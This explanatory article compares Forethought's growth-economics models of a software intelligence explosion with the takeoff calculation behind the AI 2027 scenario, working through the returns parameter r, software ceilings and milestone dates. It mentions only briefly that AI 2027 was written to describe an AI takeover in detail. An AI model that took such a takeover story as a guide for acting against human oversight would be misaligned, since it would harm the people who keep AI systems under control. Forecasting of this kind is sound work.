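# Returns to AI software research: semi-endogenous models of an intelligence explosion compared with the AI 2027 takeoff

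## Why automated AI research could speed up or slow down

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement helps produce the next. Forecasts of how quickly AI might go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them depend heavily on whether this would happen and how long it would last.

Automated AI research could speed up because a company can run many copies of an AI that does research, and a better version gives it more research labour without hiring anybody. It could slow down because researchers tend to pick the easy gains first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates if research labour grows faster than this difficulty, and slows if the difficulty grows faster, even with AI doing all the research.

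### Software and compute

AI developers can build a better system by using more compute, the computing power that goes into training and running it, or by improving its software. In this literature, software means everything except the amount of compute: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts that lets a model work through a long task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 scaled up with far more compute. For ChatGPT, OpenAI improved the software instead, modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation.

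Some software gains let a system do the same thing with less compute, and others let it do something new. The two kinds overlap, because a developer can use the compute it saves for a larger model. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the model faster and cheaper, while its move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made it more capable.

Researchers combine compute and software progress in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 units of compute. A year later it has 300 units, and better software lets each unit do what three did before. The new training run is worth 900 of the old units, so effective compute has grown ninefold. If the company's supply of chips then stops growing, only further software improvements can raise its effective compute.

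Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the recent growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, and assumes that compute and software have each contributed half of recent progress. Effective compute measures some gains better than others. Researchers can measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach an old test score, but nobody has a good way to convert ChatGPT's conversational manner into an equivalent amount of compute.

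The distinction matters because AI research affects the two inputs at very different speeds. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out that a company can apply a better algorithm to its next model almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture at scale. They and Forethought therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI drives accelerating progress by improving its own software, with no additional compute. Holding compute fixed is a conservative simplification, since AI companies would presumably keep buying chips.

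### Ideas get harder to find

For decades, economists have studied what could slow this loop, though with human researchers in mind. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a constant number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, and that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this, because research effort had expanded enormously and growth rates had not risen with it.

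Jones proposed a modified model in which research still produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on factors economists usually take as given, including population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Each further gain needs more research than the last, so steady progress requires a growing research workforce, and a human workforce cannot grow faster than the population forever.

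National totals could mislead if research on each product stays as productive as ever and the extra researchers are simply spread over more products. To test this, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines individual industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

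In the working-paper version of the same study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted, but productivity fell in every version, by a factor of 8 in the most conservative and 26 in a broad one. The study also found that research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year.

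Ideas do get harder to find, at least where economists have looked. This alone does not determine what happens once AI does the research, because the limit on growth in Jones's model depends on a research workforce that grows only as fast as the human population, whereas an AI workforce grows whenever the software improves.

Forethought's March paper uses a toy model to show how progress can slow even as the number of AI researchers grows. A fixed stock of chips initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double how efficiently the researchers run, so after two months the same chips can run two of them. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

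If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the pair finishes it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half with each doubling, each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite progress eight months after the start, but real software would hit physical limits well before then.

Ideas get harder to find whether AI research speeds up or slows down. Research speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice the work of the last one, and slows down if it takes more. In semi-endogenous models, this depends on the returns parameter r, and research accelerates only if r is above 1. The toy model leaves out a good deal, including any improvement in the AI researchers' ability as their numbers grow and any time they spend waiting for experiments to finish.

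Under Moore's Law, chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of density therefore took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before, far below the dividing line of twice as much. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, chip progress would have accelerated sharply. It did not, because making chips denser does not by itself increase the number of researchers.

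In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, the same feedback loop would have slowed down. According to Bloom and colleagues, research effort there has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, faster than productivity, so each doubling of productivity took more than twice the research effort of the last. Research can therefore speed up or slow down even when ideas get harder to find, and a forecast about AI needs an estimate of how fast they get harder to find in AI software.

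### Two forecasts from 2025

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, approached the problem through growth economics. In its March 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether a software intelligence explosion would happen at all. They wanted to warn people that fast progress on unchanged hardware would make most proposals for regulating AI outdated, because those proposals track computer hardware.

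In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published their paper on how quick and how big the explosion would be. They simulated progress after the full automation of AI research and estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in a year at about 20 per cent. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

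AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland worked on it full time, Romeo Dean worked part time and contributed the compute and security forecasts, and the writer Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team saw many claims that an AI takeover could happen but hardly any attempts to describe one in detail. A concrete scenario would give other people something to disagree with or build on, and would reach a wider audience than an abstract argument.

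The separate takeoff supplement, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, contains the calculation behind the story's fastest stretch. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each step without AI, then adjusts for how much AI would speed them up. The resulting median is about a year from superhuman coding to superintelligence. But Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the takeoff forecast late, when changing the plot would have been a lot of work. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

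Davidson and Houlden place AI 2027 towards the aggressive end of their range. By a rough calculation, Forethought's August paper gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027. Knowing what each forecast is timing helps explain why the forecasts differ.

### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into the periods between four kinds of AI system. Forethought uses one starting point, ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation").

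| System | What it can do | Copies and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding work of AI research, as well as the company's best engineer | 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers, each 30 times faster than the best engineer |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All the work of AI research, including the choice of experiments, as well as the best human researcher | The same multiples, measured against the best researcher |
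| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company | The same multiples |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, ahead of the best human professional by twice the gap between the best and the median in that field | No separate figure |
| ASARA, as the August paper defines it | All the work of AI research, as well as the human researcher it replaces | 30 copies of each researcher, thinking at 30 times human speed |

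A superhuman coder must also use little enough compute for the company to run all those copies on 5 per cent of its total. But it may lack research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In the typical case Kokotajlo and Lifland have in mind, leading human scientists still decide what to investigate, and large teams of AI agents rapidly carry out the research. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, because coding turns out to be the last skill AI acquires.

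In the definition of the superintelligent researcher, "twice the gap" refers to a gap measured in doublings. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. The superintelligent researcher is then four doublings above the best human, so its labour is worth sixteen times as much. The definition can therefore describe a very large jump, and the size of that jump depends on how much human researchers differ from one another.

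The definition of ASARA changed between Forethought's two papers. In March it meant any AI able to do all the tasks of AI research, however many copies a company could run, which left the amount of research labour open. Eth and Davidson noted that if early systems needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, ten million of them might do the work of only a few thousand people. Davidson and Houlden fixed the amount for their simulation at 30 copies working at 30 times the speed, or 900 times the original research labour.

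They judge that ASARA is "probably closer" to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher. The superhuman researcher amounts to replacing everyone at the company with someone as good as its best scientist, and they expect one such scientist to be worth much more than 30 average ones. If so, the two forecasts start from roughly the same point. The match is loose because ASARA by definition chooses its own experiments, which a superhuman coder may do badly, while the superhuman coder writes code as well as the best engineer, which ASARA need not do.

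In late 2026, AI research still depended on people. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that human researchers were still in control. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight.

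## The growth equation and the condition r above 1

Davidson and Houlden's simulation applies a Jones-style growth equation to AI software alone. It replaces Jones's human workforce with an AI workforce that grows as the software improves.

### The law of motion

Apart from constants that only set the units, Forethought's August paper uses three equations:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

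L ∝ S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. The research input R combines L, the researchers' cognitive labour, with C, the compute they use for experiments. C stays fixed, and the constant a sets the starting pace.

The exponent α is labour's share in research. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5, so with compute fixed, doubling labour raises research input by only 41 per cent. The exponent λ reflects what economists call stepping on toes, where people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At their value of 0.6, doubling research input makes progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. At their value of 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate from the same research effort by about 16 per cent.

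The third equation makes research labour proportional to software. This holds by definition, because Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves in some other way that speeds up research just as much. A smarter or faster AI therefore counts as more copies. This keeps the model to one variable, but somebody has to decide how many copies a given gain in ability equals.

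### The dividing line

To see whether progress speeds up, substitute the third equation into the second and the second into the first. Compute is constant, so it disappears into a constant k. Dividing by S then gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt) / S = k · S^(λα−β)

The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to this growth rate. When software goes from S to 2S, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λα is larger than β and longer if it is smaller. Written as a ratio, this is the returns parameter:

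r = λα / β

At the paper's medians, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of software doubles the research labour, which raises the growth rate by 23 per cent. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 16 per cent. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 3.5 per cent per doubling. At r = 1 they would cancel, and software would keep doubling at a constant interval.

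While humans still do the research, if their workforce grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast as the workforce. With r at 1.2, if the workforce doubled every two years, software would eventually double every 20 months. More generally, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many.

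Researchers define r in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as λ/β, without α, which suits research where labour and compute grow together. Davidson and Houlden write their ratio as r_cog to show that it counts only the return to cognitive labour. Their medians would give 2.4 under the λ/β definition, twice their own figure.

How sharply progress accelerates also depends on λα by itself, which Davidson and Houlden call p. p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if a company suddenly doubled its parallel labour. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. The examples in Forethought's March paper leave out stepping on toes, which amounts to setting p at 1. With r at 3, each doubling then takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. With p at 0.3 it takes 87 per cent as long, so progress still accelerates but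 much more gently.

### Why r may exceed 1

Eth and Davidson argued in March that researchers can estimate r before AI automates any of the research. Human effort on AI software has been growing for years, and the software has been improving. If software has doubled more often than cumulative effort has, r is above 1, and AI systems would get the same returns when they took over the work.

Eth and Davidson's main evidence comes from image recognition, where developers have needed less and less compute to train a system to a given standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an r of 1.4 there, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software, including chess programs and logic solvers, ran from 0.8 to 3.5. Eth and Davidson thought these figures were too low for AI research as a whole, because later improvements such as fine-tuning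 and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training methods, and because efficiency measures miss much of what makes a new model more capable. They adjusted upward by up to a factor of two for each reason and arrived at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then reduced their range for r to about 0.5 to 2, because all the evidence comes from years in which researchers had ever more compute for experiments. Some of the apparent returns to human ingenuity may have come from that extra compute. The reduced range includes values above and below 1, and they concluded only that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

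Returns of this size would not be unusual for computing. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing power had historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for recent AI chips, though both figures may be too high. Software on a fixed set of chips must have some limit, where r would fall to zero. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI able to do all AI research. Humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, but that doesn't suggest they are close to the highest possible intelligence. The earlier ASARA arrives, the more room for software improvement will remain, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

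The argument also assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort keeps producing a similar number of software doublings. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by analogy with manufacturing, where the costs of aircraft, ships, transistors and solar panels have tended to fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The analogy is loose because economists often attribute those savings mainly to practice on the production line. Eth and Davidson accept that their analysis could be overturned if the assumption is wrong.

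If r is below 1, progress could still be fast for a while. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer, yet software still improves about 30-fold within the first year. If compute keeps growing, progress might not slow at all. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up software progress without an explosion if compute grew at a constant rate.

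Later work has kept the condition and updated the estimates of r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has support well beyond Forethought. Eth and Davidson are also coauthors, which makes the paper less useful as an independent check. The paper calls the evidence preliminary. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* goes further, attributing the experts' continuing disagreement to flawed data and models.

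A more basic objection is that research labour may not be a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard equation enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection applies directly to Davidson and Houlden, who treat greater ability as equivalent to more copies.

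Tadepalli's alternative model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Each has its own return, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while improving only capability forces the company to spread the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07, both with wide margins, and finds an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations. The model covers a period in which humans still do some of the research, so its returns aren't directly comparable with r. But separating capability from efficiency leaves the forecast about as uncertain as before.

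### What r does to the timing

Suppose software has recently doubled every three months and ASARA at first makes progress eight times faster, Davidson and Houlden's median from several rough estimates. The first doubling after automation then takes three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days. If r stays constant and p is 0.3, later doublings lengthen or shorten by a fixed percentage, and simple arithmetic gives the totals:

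| Case | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace, no automation | The same | 30 months | 72 months |
| r = 0.6 | 15 per cent longer | 7.6 months | 68 months |
| r = 1 | The same | 3.8 months | 9 months |
| r = 1.2 | 3 per cent shorter | 3.2 months | 6.2 months |
| r = 2.4 | 11 per cent shorter | 2.3 months | 3.1 months |

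Over the first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, r makes less difference than one might expect. Even at r = 0.6, the AI researchers finish about four times sooner than humans would at the recent pace. The value of r matters more after that. At r = 0.6, the eightfold speed-up is gone after 15 doublings, and software is back to doubling every three months. By the 24th doubling, the AI researchers have saved only four months of the six years humans would need. At r = 2.4, the last 14 of those doublings take less than a month.

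The initial speed-up changes the times in all the automated cases by the same proportion, while r determines whether the curve steepens or flattens. If ASARA made progress only twice as fast, every time in those rows would be four times longer, and ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take 13 months. If it made progress 32 times faster, the same doublings would take under four weeks.

The three-month doubling time is a rough conversion of Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shortened this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because they measure software in copies of a researcher. A longer doubling time would lengthen every time in the table by the same proportion.

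When r is above 1, software in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, as it did in the toy model, because an endless series of intervals that each shrink by the same percentage has a finite total. That total is about 11 months at r = 1.2 and 3.3 months at r = 2.4. When r is 1 or below, the intervals never shrink, so software can grow without limit but never reaches infinity.

### The ceiling

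Davidson and Houlden give software a ceiling, which they call its effective limit, because better software can only get so much out of given hardware. No software could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert, for example. Each time software doubles in their simulation, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. r is therefore at half its starting value after half the doublings.

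This rule matters a lot when r starts only slightly above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The paper's median ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away at recent rates, so acceleration would end after less than two years' worth of progress. It would have added little speed by then, because even at a constant r of 1.2, software must double 20 times to double the pace of progress. In the median case, nearly all the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump. If r starts at 2.4, acceleration is much stronger and lasts for more than half the distance, or over six years' worth of progress.

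Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling on training efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above ASARA's level. The first of their two steps compares ASARA with human learning. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning, and suppose that a company trains ASARA with 10^28. ASARA would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six.

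Their second step is to estimate how much better than a human a learner could be, and this is mostly guesswork. By the rules that AI developers use to match training data to model size, the brain sees far too little data for its number of connections, and correcting this might bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material, more time on relevant subjects and freedom from biological constraints would add more. The full list of gains came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lowered the upper end to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice. For comparison, the largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

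The steady decline in r is another guess. r might fall sharply long before software reaches its limit if further progress required experiments too large for the company's compute. It might also stay high until software was within a factor of ten of that limit. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction.

### The simulation

The paper's forecast is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

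| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median r of 1.2 comes from the image-recognition estimate after several upward and downward adjustments. Although r and p both contain λα, Davidson and Houlden draw them independently because the available evidence is about r directly. If p is high in one run, they would rather keep their view of r and infer that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

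The results are measured in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Software is assumed to have contributed only half of recent progress, so with compute held fixed, a year of software progress at the recent pace counts as half a year of overall progress. Three years of overall progress therefore require six years of software progress, which is 24 doublings at one every three months. To fit that into one year, software has to improve six times faster than it has recently.

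Before rounding, the simulation gives a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41 and 12 per cent. Three years is about the time OpenAI took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think the results deserve one significant figure at most, but they would keep the broader conclusion that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than it has been recently and might be ten times faster. Progress thirty times faster would need a new paradigm or an implausibly distant ceiling.

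Both results follow fairly directly from the input ranges. If r stayed at exactly 1, three years of progress within a year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and about 60 per cent of draws exceed that. Ten years of progress requires a ceiling at least that far away, which 60 per cent of draws have, and usually requires r to start above 1, which it does in 58 per cent. Both conditions hold in about 35 per cent of draws, but the simulated figure is only about half that, mainly because r starts to fall from the first doubling. The chance of an extreme explosion therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the input with the least evidence.

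Another weakness is training data, which the model counts as part of software. One reader objected on the LessWrong forum that much recent progress came from text already on the internet, which AI researchers can't discover a second time. Davidson agreed in a reply under Forethought's post that data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He wrote that AI systems would have to produce their own training material and probably wouldn't find anything as easy to use as the internet. But internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical work, so material designed for that purpose might do better.

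Davidson and Houlden also tried two versions of the model that were more realistic. The first deals with training time. A leading model can take months to train, which could delay an explosion however quickly AI researchers produced new ideas. Eth and Davidson had argued in March that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

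In the August version, training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. If five doublings were previously enough to double the pace, the company now needs six. This barely changes the results. The probability of three years of progress within one year is 57 per cent, against 56 per cent in a matching run without retraining, and the probability of ten years of progress within one year is 19 per cent, against 17 per cent. The change also makes slowdowns milder, because a company whose progress is slowing can use longer training runs.

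The second version starts before full automation, with AI speeding up software research by 10 per cent. The boost then grows over five years to the full amount drawn for ASARA. The chance of three years of progress within a year rises only to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress within a year nearly doubles, from 17 to 32 per cent.

Most of that increase comes from different inputs. Davidson and Houlden had lowered r in the main model to allow for easy improvements that earlier AI would already have found. They removed this discount when they simulated the earlier period directly, which raised the median r to 1.7. They also moved the ceiling further away by three years' worth of progress. Davidson told another commenter that with the same inputs, the gradual version would have produced a slower takeoff than the main model.

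## How AI 2027 calculates its takeoff

AI 2027's takeoff forecast divides the path from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence into three gaps, rather than using a single growth equation. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. They are wary of relying on mathematical models to predict jumps in AI capabilities, and prefer to reason about specific capability levels. But they see the two approaches as complementary, and for the second and third gaps they borrow a curve of diminishing returns from Davidson.

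### Human-only years and the progress multiplier

To estimate the human-only years, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a company has just built a superhuman coder but cannot use it to do research. The company keeps the same researchers and the same chips, and no new training run can use more computation than the superhuman coder's did. AI models can still serve as experimental subjects or generate training data, but humans have to choose the experiments, write the code and improve the training process. The human-only years are the time the researchers would need to reach the next milestone under these conditions.

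The progress multiplier measures how much faster the company's research would go with AI than without it. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. For the comparison without AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the human workforce they would expect the company to have if AI had automated nothing. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed.

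The multiplier compares how fast research goes with AI and with humans alone, starting from the same software and therefore the same unsolved problems. Lifland told AXRP that this is why he and Kokotajlo could simply divide the time humans would need by the multiplier. If humans would take three years to cross a gap and AI made research five times faster, the company would take three-fifths of a year. If software were already close to its limits, even an AI with a multiplier of a million would make little progress, because humans would make almost none.

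The human-only years therefore have to account for the growing difficulty of research. They rise from 4 in the first gap to 19 in the second and 95 in the third. Davidson and Houlden represent the same difficulty with the parameter β.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first gap by asking what a superhuman coder might still lack as a researcher. They give a 15 per cent chance that it lacks nothing, in which case the gap takes no time to cross. People have been poor at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and an AI might learn most of what research requires from training on code. A great engineer and a great scientist may plan their work and notice dead ends in much the same way and differ mainly in what they know.

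AI 2027 gives a 25 per cent chance that the coder lacks some research skills but that developers could teach them without using more compute than it took to train the coder. Developers would have to build new training environments, which are practice tasks with scored results. For example, an AI might have to manage a team of coding agents, predict the result of an experiment before running it, or name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only training data from before then.

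Such tasks are harder to score than code, which either passes its tests or fails them. But some of the superhuman coder's work would also have been hard to score, such as writing code that does what a scientist intended. The methods that worked for that might work here with some adjustment. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human engineers would need about 2 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 4.

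In another 30 per cent of cases, the new training would take much more compute, perhaps because the AI has to practise on large projects that take years of its own working time. The company has no extra compute, so its researchers must first make training more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would take about 5 years, with an interval of 2 to 15.

The remaining 30 per cent covers cases where the obstacle is scientific. Research may require an AI to learn from much less data than coding does, or developers may need training methods that work without a clear right answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland again estimate about 5 years, with the same interval. They expect such a barrier to take years, not decades, to overcome. They cite the progress of game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero within a decade.

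Combining these cases, they use a 15 per cent chance of no gap at all and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The distribution is lognormal, so it has a longer tail of slow outcomes than of fast ones. They did not calculate diminishing returns for this gap but allowed for them by intuition. The figures are rough, and elsewhere in the supplement Kokotajlo and Lifland put the 90th percentile for the same gap at 20 years.

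AI 2027 also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. This makes a short first gap more likely, because most obstacles that could prevent a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented the coder.

### The two later gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the research needed to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher from an earlier step, between an AI as good as the company's median researcher and the superhuman researcher. The later gap is by definition twice as large, measured in doublings of the value of research labour. They assume that each doubling of cumulative research raises the value of the AI's labour by the same proportion, so the later gap needs twice as many doublings of cumulative research.

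AI 2027 assumes that by the time AI matches the median researcher, about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace will have gone into it. Humans would then need about 5 more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. This is slightly longer than the 4 years for the first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, because AI would probably match the median researcher slightly before it became a superhuman coder.

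Cumulative research therefore rises from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. A gap twice as large requires a factor of 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which takes the total from 15 years to about 34, adding the 19 years in the forecast. For this calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland need to assume that r stays constant but don't need to choose its value, although their numbers imply an r of about 4.

The method magnifies any error in the 5-year estimate. If that step took 10 years, cumulative research would double from 10 years to 20. It would then have to quadruple to 80, so the second gap would take 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for the step is 1 to 25 years, which becomes 2.3 to 380 years for the second gap.

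The third gap, to artificial superintelligence, covers every cognitive task and compares the AI with each whole profession instead of one company's researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that meeting this wider standard requires slightly less than another jump the size of the second gap, and that extending the AI's ability to all other fields requires about half such a jump, because many of its research skills would carry over.

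That makes about 1.25 jumps, which AI 2027 raises to 1.5 to allow for changes in r. Starting from 34 years of cumulative research, humans would take about 80 years to make 1.5 jumps. The simulation draws the inputs from ranges and gives a median of 95 years.

The 80 per cent interval for the time humans would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The upper end is so high because the research required compounds with each jump. If the step from median to superhuman researcher takes 10 years, each jump quadruples cumulative research. At 7.5 jumps, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, humans would need 2.6 million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress slowing dramatically if the company never adds compute.

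### From human-only years to calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder a progress multiplier of 5, the superhuman researcher 25, the superintelligent researcher 250 and artificial superintelligence 2,000. For the superhuman coder, they multiplied guesses about the gains from fast, cheap coding, which would, for instance, let teams run smaller experiments and waste less compute. The multipliers of 25 and 250 draw on surveys of AI researchers, and the 2,000 is a further extrapolation.

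AI improves as the company crosses each gap, so the multiplier rises along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially, so equal steps through a gap raise it by equal percentages. In the first gap, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. It is about 11 at the halfway point, because each half of the gap multiplies it by about 2.2.

Let H be the human-only years for a gap, m₁ the multiplier at its start and m₂ the multiplier at its end. When a share x of the work is complete, the multiplier is m₁ · (m₂/m₁)^x. Each small slice of the work would take humans H · dx, and takes the company that amount divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the slices gives:

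time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the first gap, this is 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61 = 0.40 years, or about five months. The first of the four years of human-only work takes two months, and the last takes 18 days. If the multiplier had stayed at 5, the gap would have taken nearly ten months.

| Gap | Human-only years (80 per cent interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Years by the formula | Published median, in years |
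|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15 per cent chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 and 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first row differs because the 4 years used in the formula excludes cases with no gap. Including them lowers the median to about 3.3 human-only years, or 0.33 calendar years. The formula also comes very close to the published 90th percentile for that gap, 0.95 years.

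Kokotajlo and Lifland presumably interpolated the speed-up by the share of work completed. They describe interpolating it "over time", which could also mean that the multiplier grows exponentially with calendar time, but that would give only 0.19 years for the second gap and 0.11 years for the third.

The published 80 per cent interval for the second gap ends at 56 calendar years, but 380 human-only years convert to about 6 calendar years. The 56 is probably a misprint, since the forecast's interval for the superintelligent researcher ends in 2034.

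The human-only years grow about fivefold from each gap to the next, but the speed-up grows faster. Averaged over the work, the speed-up is about 10 times in the first gap, 64 times in the second and nearly 600 times in the third, so each gap takes less time than the one before.

### The dates

| Milestone | Median forecast | 80 per cent interval | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | None | March 2027 |
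| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

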